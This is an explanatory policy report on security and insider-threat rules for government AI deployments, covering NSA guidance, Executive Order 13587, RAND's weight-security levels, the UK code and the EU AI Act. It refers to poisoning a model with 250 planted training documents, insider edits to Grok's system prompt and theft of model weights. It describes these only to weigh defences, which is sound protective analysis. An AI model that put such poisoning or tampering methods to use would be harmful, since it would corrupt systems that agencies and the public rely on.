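In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is for organisations that run AI systems built by others, as most government agencies do. It recommends requiring MFA for administrators and giving them separate computers for administrative work, known as privileged access workstations. The workstation recommendation goes beyond the controls in the NIST table.

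The agencies also recommended checking the signatures or hashes of model files before using them, keeping code and model files under version control, and rerunning the full set of tests before deploying a new version. The advice is not binding, but a buyer can require any of it in a contract.

*AI Data Security*, published by most of the same agencies in May 2025, advises organisations to track where training data came from and to have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. If the benefits agency did this, the version containing the 250 planted letters would carry the colleague's signature, made either by the colleague or by someone who had stolen their key. In December 2025 a larger group issued guidance on using AI in systems that run physical equipment, such as power stations. Both documents are also advisory.

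### Insider threat programmes

Executive Order 13587 is binding and requires every agency that operates or uses a classified network to have a programme for preventing and detecting insider threats. President Obama signed it in October 2011, after WikiLeaks had published large numbers of classified documents. Under minimum standards issued in 2012, each agency names a senior official to run the programme, trains its staff, monitors users on classified networks, and combines information from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices. Combining this information is important because each office may hold only some of it. For example, the personnel office may know that an engineer has lost an appeal over a dismissal, while the security office sees the same engineer copying files at midnight.

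The programmes cover contractors who have access to classified information, and a separate federal rule requires companies with security clearances to run their own programmes. Supplier engineers who work on a classified deployment, as OpenAI's do, would normally fall under both.

The order does not require an insider threat programme for unclassified systems, such as GenAI.mil or the benefits assistant. An agency can extend its programme to them, and NIST's catalogue lists such a programme as a control for the whole organisation, outside the three baselines. An agency that already has the staff and procedures for its classified network could cover the assistant's administrators at fairly low cost.

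The rules cover supplier staff without clearances less well. Every baseline includes a control on outside personnel that requires a contractor to tell the agency when someone with access to the agency's system leaves or changes jobs. That covers Park, the contractor's engineer, but not an engineer who trains the next version of the model at the supplier's offices and has never had an account at the agency. NIST has a control for screening developers, but only the high baseline includes it, so for a moderate system the agency has to ask for screening in the contract.

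### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as advice for companies that develop the most advanced models. They set out five levels of security and defined each by the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate scale of the attack | Assumption about insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Insiders are not among the main attackers |
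| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | The same as level 1 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | An employee may try to steal the weights |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A state may recruit or pressure an employee |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The same as level 4, with far greater resources |

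Level 3 is the first to address insider threats, so a company could meet level 2 even if a disgruntled engineer could steal its model weights. At the top two levels, the company must plan for the possibility that someone it has vetted and trusts is working for a foreign government.

RAND's budgets are from 2024 and now look high for attacks on computer networks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network cheaply, so an attacker with $10,000 can probably attempt more today than RAND assumed.

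RAND wrote the levels more to prevent theft of weights than tampering, and some of the protections do nothing against tampering. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes if each weight needs two bytes. If the company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that store the model, a thief needs about 140 days to copy it. The same limit would not delay someone who adds a sentence to a system prompt or 250 documents to the training data, because neither change requires any data to leave.

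Other measures help with both problems, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and running an insider threat programme. An agency whose supplier says it has reached level 3 should still ask who can change the training data and who approves a release.

### The British code and the EU's law

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It has 13 principles, some for developers and some for organisations that operate AI systems. Unlike NIST's outline, it deals with system prompts directly. Under the code, developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works, and publish hashes of the model components they release. A customer with access to such a log could have checked xAI's account of the edits to Grok, though the log would not have stopped the edits.

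ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is voluntary too, but a British department can make it binding on a supplier by putting it in the contract, which is simpler than writing its own requirements.

The EU's AI Act is a law that applies to public bodies as well as companies. Systems that help decide who gets public benefits count as high-risk under the Act, so the benefits assistant would qualify if the agency were in Europe. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

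Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Read literally, this covers the stranger who stole Ortiz's session token but not Ortiz, who is an authorised insider. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and that requirement is not limited to poisoning by third parties. Other articles help more with insiders by requiring the system to log events automatically and its provider to have a procedure for managing modifications. An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on those duties.

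None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefit decisions, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

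Since August 2025, the Act has separately required suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers.
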